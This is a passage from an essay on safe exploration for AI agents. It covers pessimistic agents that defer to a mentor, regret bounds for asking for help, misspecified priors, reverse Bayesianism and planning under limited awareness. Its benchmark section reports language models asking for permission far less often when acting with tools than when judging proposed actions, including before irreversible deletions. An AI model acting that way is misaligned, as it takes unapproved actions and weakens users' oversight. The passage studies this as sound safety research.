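As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can reduce the twin's probability relative to the truth until E happens. If β is high enough, the twin always stays among the environments the agent considers, so any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another action. If every action has a worst-case value of 0, it asks the mentor.

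The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it, but the agent must be extremely cautious. If w and c are both 0.01, β must be 0.999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which could make the agent's initial probability for the truth much larger. They don't say how fast the agent catches up with its mentor, and computing its policy is infeasible except with very simple lists of environments.

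The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave like its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, but the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. An observer who tests the sequence for bias will eventually be 99% sure that the coin isn't fair, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

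Yet by the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take the action that first makes the observer so sure. So in most runs, the mentor must take that action on one of the occasions when the agent asks her. This means she can complete a harmful sequence that she would never have begun. She has to be safe both in the situations she normally meets and in those the agent leads her into.

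### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee in response to their destruction theorem. Mentee explores only by letting a mentor act. It decides when to explore in nearly the same way as Inq, but it considers what it expects to learn about the mentor as well as about the environment. As with Inq, its probability of exploring goes to zero.

When Mentee isn't asking the mentor, it maximizes ordinary expected utility. If its effective horizon stays bounded, its value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers, but they don't assume that the policy is good.

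Mentee has no equivalent of the pessimistic agent's safety theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still destroy itself when it acts on its own, because it generalizes badly from what it has seen. This is partly because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. If the mentor always walks around a staircase, Mentee learns that she avoids stairs but doesn't infer that stairs are dangerous. Kosoy's agent can infer this, because each of its hypotheses connects the mentor's behaviour with the facts that make an action safe.

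Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the 10 × 10 grids with traps where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had all failed. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee considered 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies, one for each way of assigning a non-empty set of allowed directions to every cell. Over 20 runs, it let the mentor act on about 6.7% of steps and received more reward on average than the mentor or any of the other three agents.

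This shows that a mentor who knows only what to avoid can be very useful, but it doesn't show what happens when the mentor is wrong. She never entered a trap in these grids, and Mentee's model of her had the right form.

Cohen and colleagues accept that a mentor who watches the agent and vetoes dangerous actions is better than one who says what she would do, if she can recognize the danger in time. But she may avoid a complicated and fatal sequence of actions only because it would never occur to her, and then fail to see the danger when the agent begins it. In such cases, asking her what she would do is safer than asking her whether the agent's plan is safe.

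### Surviving every round

None of these results gives a useful limit on the number of questions when the agent never meets the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem with survival as the only goal. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T rounds is the product

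μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T,

where μₜ is the payoff in round t. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality we see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was.

Because the chances of surviving each round are multiplied together, the standard is much stricter than sublinear regret. An agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. For a 99% chance, its average risk per round must be about 0.00001 or less. The total regret therefore has to go to zero as T grows, while ordinary learning theory requires this only of the average regret.

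Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′, using the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x changes the probability of survival by at most L times the distance between x and x′. An agent can then reuse advice in similar situations at limited risk.

This assumption isn't enough. The paper's first theorem is that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm whose number of questions is sublinear in T, so in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

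The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section. The safe action can differ from section to section, so asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes the dangerous action in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk each time is only 1 in 40,000, but if the agent could go on after each catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 11.25. Its probability of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

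If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least e^(−L/2), about 0.61 here. The construction works because the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The construction requires a mentor whose policy could be almost anything. Plaut and colleagues avoid the result by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that the class is learnable by one of two standard measures.

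The first is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best deterministic learner. If this is finite, the theorem covers any sequence of inputs. The second is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class allows every combination of two actions. For example, suppose every policy in the class is to operate on growths larger than some cutoff and leave the rest. The VC dimension is 1, because no such policy operates on the smaller of two growths and leaves the larger. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep forcing mistakes by choosing sizes closer and closer to the cutoff.

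If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must be "σ-smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. For instance, with σ = 0.1, the adversary can give a region covering 1% of the inputs a probability of at most 10%.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In some rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that recommended a different action. In other rounds, it draws a policy according to these weights and considers the action that policy recommends. If the current input is too far from every past input for which the mentor chose that action, it asks her. Otherwise it takes the action.

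The weights limit the number of mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the danger of each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total regret and the fraction of rounds in which it asks the mentor both go to zero as T grows. When each input is a single number, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^(5/6).

Low regret means little if the mentor is likely to fail. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better not to use an AI system for a high-stakes task if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

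### From survival to reward

An agent that only has to survive may accomplish very little. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the theory to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Local generalization now means that if the agent in state s uses the mentor's action for s′ instead of the one for s, the probabilities of the next state change by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

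The proof has three steps, called reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one. Suppose states have one dimension and there are 100 million rounds. The steps then work as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

1. A standard learner that sees the mentor's choice in every round makes very few mistakes. The agent instead asks at random in about a million rounds and learns only from those. It makes up to 100 times as many mistakes as the standard learner, or about 100.
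2. The agent also asks whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.0001 away. Each remaining mistake then adds at most about 0.0001 to the probability of catastrophe, so the total added risk is about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.
3. Any algorithm with such a guarantee of survival also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with a regret of at most about T times the added risk. Here that is 100 million × 0.01, or one million.

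The third step needs no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be and the loss from choosing worse actions there. Small errors slightly change the probabilities of the agent reaching each state, and a mistake loses at most one unit of reward in each of the T rounds. Because the agent never uses rewards to choose its actions, the survival guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function at once, so Plaut and colleagues can pick one that measures how the agent's states differ from the mentor's.

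With n dimensions, the agent asks at random in about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) rounds and uses a distance threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)). It then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. Multiplying the number of mistakes by the threshold gives a total added risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), and multiplying that by T gives a regret of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions has the same exponent, so both are sublinear.

### More dimensions and more questions

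The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. This table again leaves out constants and logarithms, which would usually make the figures worse.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound on questions after 100 million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the bound down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1% of rounds | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.6% of rounds | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 43% of rounds | 10⁴⁴ |

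The figures for average regret are the same. These figures arise because the agent needs examples close to every situation it may meet. With a threshold of 0.1, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten examples, but covering a ten-dimensional cube takes about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. They note that earlier work on infinite state spaces where every error is recoverable has the same exponent for regret, which suggests that the bounds are weak because of the number of dimensions rather than the risk of irrecoverable errors. Records of the mentor's past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent needs to ask.

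Even in the one-dimensional case, a mentor who spends a minute on each of a million questions will need about eight working years to answer them all. The model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but a driver asked to take over just before a crash may be unable to respond in time.

The agent also needs to measure distances correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. These normally carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will treat a dangerous case as familiar and won't ask the mentor. They reply that a good measure of distance would put the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know the measure, only how far the current state is from the nearest relevant example. This still requires the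 agent to detect unfamiliar situations perfectly, which they acknowledge is an open problem. A designer who knew where all the jumps were would already have much of the knowledge the mentor is supposed to supply.

The regret in this theorem is relative to the mentor. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1, but the agent's regret is zero if the mentor would also have entered Hell. The courier's agent would have no reason to try an excellent shortcut if its mentor always took the main road. Kosoy's agent would learn to use the shortcut if the mentor sometimes took it, but its guarantee holds only for finitely many states. Matching the mentor is a sensible goal for a task that an ordinary professional does well enough, but a poor one if the agent's purpose is to discover something that nobody knows.

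### When no mentor is available

As AI systems become more numerous, giving each one a human supervisor may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy that works well in familiar situations. That policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent experiments only in a trusted region around the familiar cases and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful.

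Liaw and Plaut prove that regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is very unfamiliar, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would be good. Their bound also gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows. And many agents, such as a car on a motorway, can't safely do nothing.

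### Do real agents know when to ask?

The theorems assume an agent that can tell when it needs help, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is hard in practice. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained novice agents on easy versions of games and simulated robot tasks. They then gave the novices unfamiliar versions, where they could get help, at a penalty, from an expert they had never worked with. The study compared 23 methods for deciding whether the novice or the expert should act at each step, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a near-optimal policy trained directly on the test conditions.

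Language models have shown a similar weakness. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or obscured. The models could get these facts by asking a simulated human the right questions. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for the missing facts. On the programming tasks, the figures were 67–85% and 1–9%.

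On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing facts, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. Opus found only 11% when it could read the task description but not explore the database, so most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions. It got better at asking questions and solving the tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

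These tests concern missing facts, and a wrong guess in them does no lasting harm. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) covers permission and includes actions that the agent can't undo. In one pair of scenarios, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can either move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. Models chose to act less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways, so reversibility may not explain the whole difference.

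All ten models in the study asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's stated judgment to predict when it will ask. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Such rules can cover the dangers a designer has thought of, but a mentor is most valuable for dangers nobody has listed.

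## Possibilities missing from the agent's model

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the true environment, or the mentor's true policy, is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A real agent's hypotheses usually leave something out, so its prior is misspecified and Bayes' rule can only shift probability among false hypotheses. Some theorists conclude that an agent needs a way to enlarge its model as well as update it.

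### Predicting with the wrong hypotheses

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that watches a series of coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and that every bias is equally likely. These assumptions lead to Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

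Suppose the flips actually come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 15 flips the agent has seen 5 heads, so it puts the chance of heads at 6/17, but the next 16 flips are all heads.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Predicted chance of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 = 0.35 | 16 heads |
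| 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 = 0.34 | 64 heads |

More data doesn't help. Each run is longer than all the earlier ones put together, so the prediction swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

The agent would have done far better with a very poor prior that included the truth. Suppose it had given the doubling pattern a probability of 0.001 and its usual assumptions the other 0.999. Those assumptions give the first 15 flips a probability of about 1 in 48,000, while the doubling pattern makes them certain. By Bayes' rule, the agent would have been about 98% sure of the pattern after those flips.

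A misspecified prior is sometimes good enough. If heads and tails simply alternate, Laplace's rule converges to a probability of 1/2 for heads, which the essay calls a reasonable approximation. That is good enough for predicting how many of the next thousand flips will be heads, but not for betting on each flip. A gambler who always bets on the outcome the rule makes likelier loses every second flip, because the outcome that is one ahead never comes up next. On the other flips the two outcomes are tied and she has to guess, so she wins only about a quarter of her bets.

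### Low regret inside the model and high regret outside it

A policy can also do well under every hypothesis in a class and terribly under one just outside it. Suppose an agent has two actions, X, which brings no loss, and Y, which always brings a loss of 1. After each action the agent sees a 0 or a 1, which its action doesn't affect. All its hypotheses are bandits, so under each one the probability of an observation depends only on the latest action.

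Suppose a policy takes Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and switches permanently to X the first time they don't. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pattern lasts for k observations with probability 1/2ᵏ. The policy's expected total loss is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and it is at most about 2.2 in any bandit. Its regret is therefore sublinear in every environment the agent considers. But if the observations always alternate, the policy loses 1 in every round, even though X was plainly better all along.

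A designer could add hypotheses in which a finite-state machine produces the observations, since a two-state machine can produce 010101. The model would still leave out other sequences, such as the one with a 1 in every position that isn't divisible by a square larger than 1 and a 0 everywhere else. A short computer program can print that sequence, but any finite-state machine gives it a probability that approaches zero as the sequence gets longer.

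Nobody would build such a policy on purpose, and a Bayes-optimal agent wouldn't choose it here. If all the agent's hypotheses imply that its actions don't affect the observations, and at least one of them allows every finite sequence, then taking Y only increases its expected loss. This argument fails if the agent thinks Y might lead to better observations later, a possibility most agents have to consider for most actions. The usefulness of a proof of low regret is therefore limited by the list of environments it covers.

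### Why an agent can't fully model a world that contains it

A problem that the essay calls irreflexivity makes it hard to extend the list to include the real world. An agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can carry out. A robot's environment includes the hardware it runs on, so an exact model of that environment would have to include the robot and all its modelling. There is also a logical problem, because the robot could adopt a policy of doing the opposite of whatever its model predicted it would do next.

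The difficulty extends to modeling other agents. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. The difficulty also affects an agent that plans to modify itself, since the agent must predict how its successor will behave. Even AIXI has this problem, because it isn't computable, so a world that contains it is not among the computable environments it considers.

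A reader of the essay replied that learning often doesn't require an exact simulation. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of dots and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both are believed to be infeasible to compute for large networks. But the agent can submit a network of 20 dots with every pair joined. The function will return 20 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the agent can tell which size it returns from a single query.

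Another comment answered that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. A useful list of hypotheses must be one that somebody can write down and an agent can feasibly learn from, and such a list is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. The two comments are compatible. The courier can choose a road without modeling every atom in the gate, but if her model is only roughly right, she can't rely on a theorem that assumes it is exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Kosoy, is an attempt to provide guarantees for hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

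### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The coin-watcher could have considered doubling runs if someone had suggested them, but sometimes the agent doesn't have the concept it needs. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this limited awareness. By their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her present decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness therefore includes forgetfulness as well as ideas that no one has had yet. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal couldn't have counted lower greenhouse emissions in its favour.

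The main example is a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting it by hand. She considers two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. She has overlooked an outcome, that the moth might attack native plants instead, and other options, such as a targeted chemical. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it worked, but some of the country's other imported pest controls turned out badly.

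Steele and Stefánsson think an agent can't predict what she will become aware of but can often predict that she will become aware of something. For example, a conservationist can reasonably expect more surprises from a new species than from using a spade.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Ordinary Bayesian learning eliminates possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that when an agent discovers new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same.

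Suppose the conservationist gives a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.1 to the moth dying out harmlessly. She then learns that the moth might attack native plants, and gives that a probability of 0.2. She divides the remaining 0.8 between the first two outcomes in their old ratio of nine to one.

| State | Before | After | Utility of releasing the moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth eats the cactus | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1 |
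| Moth dies out | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Moth attacks native plants | – | 0.2 | −3 |

If uprooting by hand has a utility of 0.5, releasing the moth was the better choice before the discovery, when its expected utility was 0.94. After the discovery, the expected utility of releasing it is about 0.15, so she should keep uprooting. If she later finds out that the moth can't live on native plants, Bayes' rule returns her probability to 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, where it began, which explains the name of the rule she applied at the discovery.

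Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice, one of which is that an agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. They build the states from the acts and consequences the agent knows about, rather than starting with a list of states. Each state specifies one consequence for every act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states, making 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four states in two.

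An agent can also discover that a familiar act may lead to a familiar consequence she had thought it couldn't cause. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. In such cases, the agent could already conceive of the states in which the act has that consequence, but she gave them zero probability. The rule now gives them some probability by reducing the probabilities of the other states proportionally.

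The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility. In the moth example, the decision depends on that probability, because releasing the moth is the better choice if the risk to native plants is below about 0.11.

### Which beliefs should stay the same?

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality. They distinguish refinement, which splits old possibilities into finer ones, from expansion, which adds possibilities outside the old ones. Suppose you are going to see a foreign film, and you expect a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You refine your possibilities if you realise that the language may be easy or difficult, and expand them if you realise that the film may be a drama.

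The rule covers basic propositions, such as "the film is in German". Under the rule, if you thought German twice as likely as French before you considered dramas, you should still think so afterwards. That often seems right, but it looks wrong if you give dramas a probability of 0.4 and know that nine in ten foreign dramas are French. The thrillers and comedies keep their two-to-one ratio, with 0.4 for German and 0.2 for French. Adding the dramas gives 0.44 for German and 0.56 for French, so French is now more likely.

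This doesn't violate Karni and Vierø's version, which preserves the probability ratios between old states such as "German thriller" and "French comedy". But their version requires the agent to know which of her new possibilities are the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's deeper objection is that she may not know this, because a growth in awareness replaces her whole set of possibilities and can change how she understands each proposition.

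Whether the conservationist should release the moth can depend on what she meant by her old second state, which she may never have settled. If she meant "the moth doesn't eat the cactus", that state already included an attack on native plants instead of the cactus. The discovery is then a refinement, and the new risk has a probability of at most 0.1. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of at least 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so she should still do it. If she meant "the moth dies out harmlessly", the discovery is an expansion, and she may reasonably decide against releasing the moth.

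*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a simpler explanation for some apparent violations, which is that people often become aware of a possibility and receive evidence at the same time. Someone who first hears of dramas from a review also learns something about what cinemas show. The paper therefore splits the change in beliefs into two steps, an expansion that preserves the old ratios and an ordinary Bayesian update that may alter them. An observer who sees only the final beliefs might wrongly conclude that the person broke the rule.

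Someone who reveals a possibility may also have a reason for doing so, which complicates the update. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who offers contracts to an agent without being aware of all the costs the agent might have. If the agent chooses what to reveal, that choice is evidence, and preserving all the ratios between the principal's old probabilities could conflict with what the principal knows about the agent's incentives. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of agent that the principal can't rule out after the disclosure. An AI system that gets new concepts from a salesman should likewise take the salesman's incentives into account when it updates its probabilities.

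### Decision trees that grow

Karni and Vierø explain how beliefs should change after a discovery, but an agent also has to act before the discovery. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) addresses this with decision trees, diagrams whose branches represent choices and chance events. An "enlivened" tree gains new branches as the agent's understanding grows.

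Hammond's example is Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. Earlier sailors saw only a choice between a short route past the island and a long detour. The sorceress Circe told Odysseus that those who took the short route stayed and died, which added a branch with a terrible outcome to his decision tree. She then told him that the crew could block their ears with wax, and finally that he could listen safely if they tied him to the mast. These new options were better than any he had known about.

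An agent can allow for surprises even if nobody has warned it about what its model leaves out. In Hammond's approach, the agent adds a chance event to a branch of its decision tree. One path from that event continues as planned, and the other leads to something the agent can't describe. The agent cuts the second path short and gives its end a "subjective evaluation", which is an estimate of what the missing part of the tree would be worth. It then maximizes expected utility in the usual way.

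Suppose a sailor gives the short route a utility of 1 and the detour 0.6. He suspects a 10% chance of something unforeseen near the island, which he values at −5. The short route is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so he takes the detour. If he valued the unforeseen event at −1, the short route would be worth 0.8 and he would take it.

The agent repeatedly drops the parts of the tree it can no longer reach, adds detail and new possibilities to what is left, and chooses the best action in the resulting tree. Dropping branches frees computing power for the rest. Hammond compares this to chess programs, which look some way ahead and then estimate the value of the position.

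A chess program can test its estimate of a position by playing out thousands of games from it, because it knows all the rules, but a sailor who has never heard of the Sirens can't include them in a simulation. Hammond accepts that full rationality would require some justification for the subjective evaluations, which the theory doesn't provide. He suggests that these evaluations could help explain the precautionary principle, which advises against actions that may cause harm while scientists still disagree about the risk. He cites a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that the value of an irreversible decision should be reduced to account for the options it destroys. By this argument, the unknown branch has a lower value when the agent can't turn back.

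Reverse Bayesianism holds within Hammond's trees in the sense that the agent recovers its original probabilities if it assumes that nothing unforeseen happens. Hammond takes Steele and Stefánsson's exceptions to show the limits of trees like his, in which every branch starts with a positive probability.

### An agent that learns new concepts

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that can enlarge its own model. In one example, a farming program chooses seeds and fertiliser for barley. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. Until then, the program's model included neither the fungus nor the option of applying fungicide. Planting more barley probably wouldn't have revealed either.

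The agent's model is a network of variables showing how they influence one another and the reward. An expert sometimes volunteers advice when the agent performs badly, and the agent can ask her questions. If she mentions an unfamiliar variable, the agent adds it and considers whether it might influence each of the others. For every existing hypothesis about what influences the crop yield, the agent moves a tenth of its probability to a version that also includes the new variable. Two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would drop to 0.54 and 0.27, and their new versions would get 0.06 and 0.03. The original hypotheses keep the same ratio to each other, as in reverse Bayesianism.

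Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards from 0 to 50. The agent started out knowing only two of the variables, one action and one outcome, and learned from 3,000 trials and messages. The researchers compared it with a baseline that never enlarged its model and with an agent that knew all 21 variables from the start. The table shows how much expected reward per decision each agent's final policy lost, averaged over 100 runs, on the problems where the learning agent did best and worst.

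| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Enlarges its model | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Enlarges its model but discards old probabilities | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never enlarges its model | 1.85 | 3.05 |

Keeping the old probabilities clearly helped. The agent that kept them also discovered more of the variables, an average of 19 compared with 17. On the barley problem, the learning agent reached a nearly optimal policy, while the baseline soon stopped improving.

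The gain in total reward during learning was much smaller. On the best problem, the learning agent collected 70,043 and the baseline 69,541, a difference of less than 1%. Each message from the expert also replaced a trial, and when she intervened at the slightest mistake, the total fell to 48,726.

These experiments support enlarging the model, but their conditions are favourable. The expert knows the whole problem and is always honest, and the agent's initial model is incomplete but not wrong. In 30% of its decisions, the agent tries an action other than the one it thinks best, which does no lasting harm because each decision is separate. Where a mistake could do lasting harm, such as ruining a farmer's soil, the agent would need a safer way to learn.

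### Pollock's case against optimal plans

Even an agent with all the right concepts may be unable to find the best plan. Pollock argues this in *Against Optimality* about autonomous agents of unlimited scope, such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. The rover might discover that sand of a certain colour is loose enough to trap it, and have to change its route. It can't redo all its plans whenever it learns something, so it makes many small plans for separate goals.

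Pollock begins by arguing that agents should choose plans rather than single actions. Suppose a truck can safely carry one ton, and the agent has a ton of gold and a ton of silver to move. Carrying both loads at once may have the highest expected utility of any single trip, even though it could damage the truck's springs. Making two trips may be better still, but an agent that compares only single trips will miss this.

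A plan has no natural end point. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office 1, which is worth 10, or to office 2, which is worth 8. Delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery might be worth 13, which is better than only delivering it to office 1. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, which is better still. Since the robot can nearly always add another useful errand, almost every plan has a better alternative. A rule that lets the robot adopt only an optimal plan would therefore exclude almost every plan.

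This problem disappears if the agent chooses a complete policy, which covers everything the agent will ever do. Pollock calls such a policy a universal plan and argues that no real agent could find one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe.

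Large numbers don't always make a problem hard, as one of Pollock's own examples shows. There are 300 blocks on a table, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove the block. Each removal earns $100 and each push costs $2. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only 10% of the time. You have 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes you can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Most people quickly see that they should push every button once and never look. The first push of a button earns an expected 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53. If the block is still there, it must be greasy, so a second push earns an expected $8. The planning programs Pollock surveyed couldn't solve this problem, and a full table of instructions would need more than 10⁷⁴⁴ entries.

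Pollock concludes that an agent needs to consider only the situations its plan might lead to. He proposes that the agent keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and judge a new plan by how it changes the master plan's expected utility. For example, recharging the battery is worth less if the master plan already includes replacing it.

An orthodox Bayesian can accept this as a description of what limited agents must do and still regard the best complete policy as the standard they fall short of. Pollock's argument about extending plans doesn't refute that standard, because nobody can extend a complete policy. His argument about computing power is more damaging in practice, because it means a real agent can't justify a choice as optimal, only as better than the alternatives it has considered.

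### Can a larger prior solve the problem?

A Bayesian can respond to all these difficulties by starting with a broader set of hypotheses. A forecaster who considers every sequence a computer could produce can easily handle the doubling coin, but needs unlimited computing power. An agent that acts as well as forecasts also faces the problems of Heaven or Hell and dogmatic priors, which arise when the set is very broad.

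Laskey proposes a way to use a large set of models without considering them all at once. The agent forecasts with one model, repeatedly draws another to compare with it, and keeps whichever has the higher posterior probability given all the data so far. If the coin-watcher drew the doubling pattern after 15 flips, it would switch at once, even with the prior of 0.001. Laskey proves that if the set is finite and contains a correct model, and the agent keeps returning to every model, its forecasts converge to the correct ones with probability 1.

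The proof gives no bound on how long this takes, and the agent has to remember everything it has seen. Laskey also describes a version for agents that forget, but it works only if the data behave in much the same way over time. During a run of a thousand heads, an agent that remembers only recent flips will find "always heads" as accurate as the doubling pattern. The theorem is also about forecasting, so it doesn't help an agent that avoids the action that would show which model is right.

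Searching a set of models can't produce a concept that none of them contains. To allow for such concepts, Bayesians can add a catch-all hypothesis that something not on the list will happen. Suppose a farmer has had seven good harvests and three poor ones. She could extend Laplace's rule by adding 1 to the count of each outcome she has seen and counting "something new" as 1. The probabilities are then 8/13 for a good harvest, 4/13 for a poor one and 1/13 for something new. If fungus ruins the next crop, they become 8/15 for a good harvest, 4/15 for a poor one, 2/15 for fungus and 1/15 for something else new. Good harvests are still twice as likely as poor ones, so the rule agrees with reverse Bayesianism. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies similar agents, who expect to meet novel objects and may revise their estimate of novelty even when they meet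 a familiar one.

The catch-all is less useful for learning which model is true. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't imply any particular number. Suppose the coin-watcher gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and treats it as a fair coin. After 15 flips of the doubling sequence, the catch-all's posterior is only about 0.015, and it still gives heads a probability of one half.

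To act on a catch-all, the agent also needs to assign a utility to an outcome it can't describe and decide which of its actions make that outcome more likely. If the conservationist gives an unknown disaster the same probability and utility whether or not she releases the moth, it has no effect on her choice. If she treats the disaster as possible only when she releases the moth, the probability and utility she picks may determine her choice.

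Past experience can sometimes supply those figures. If one in ten introduced species had caused serious harm that nobody foresaw, she could use that rate and the average damage, adjusted for what she knows about this moth. An agent considering an action with few precedents has no such record. Steele and Stefánsson mention solar radiation management, which could reduce or even reverse climate change. Its own proponents admit they can't predict its effects on a global scale.

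## Planning for the worst case

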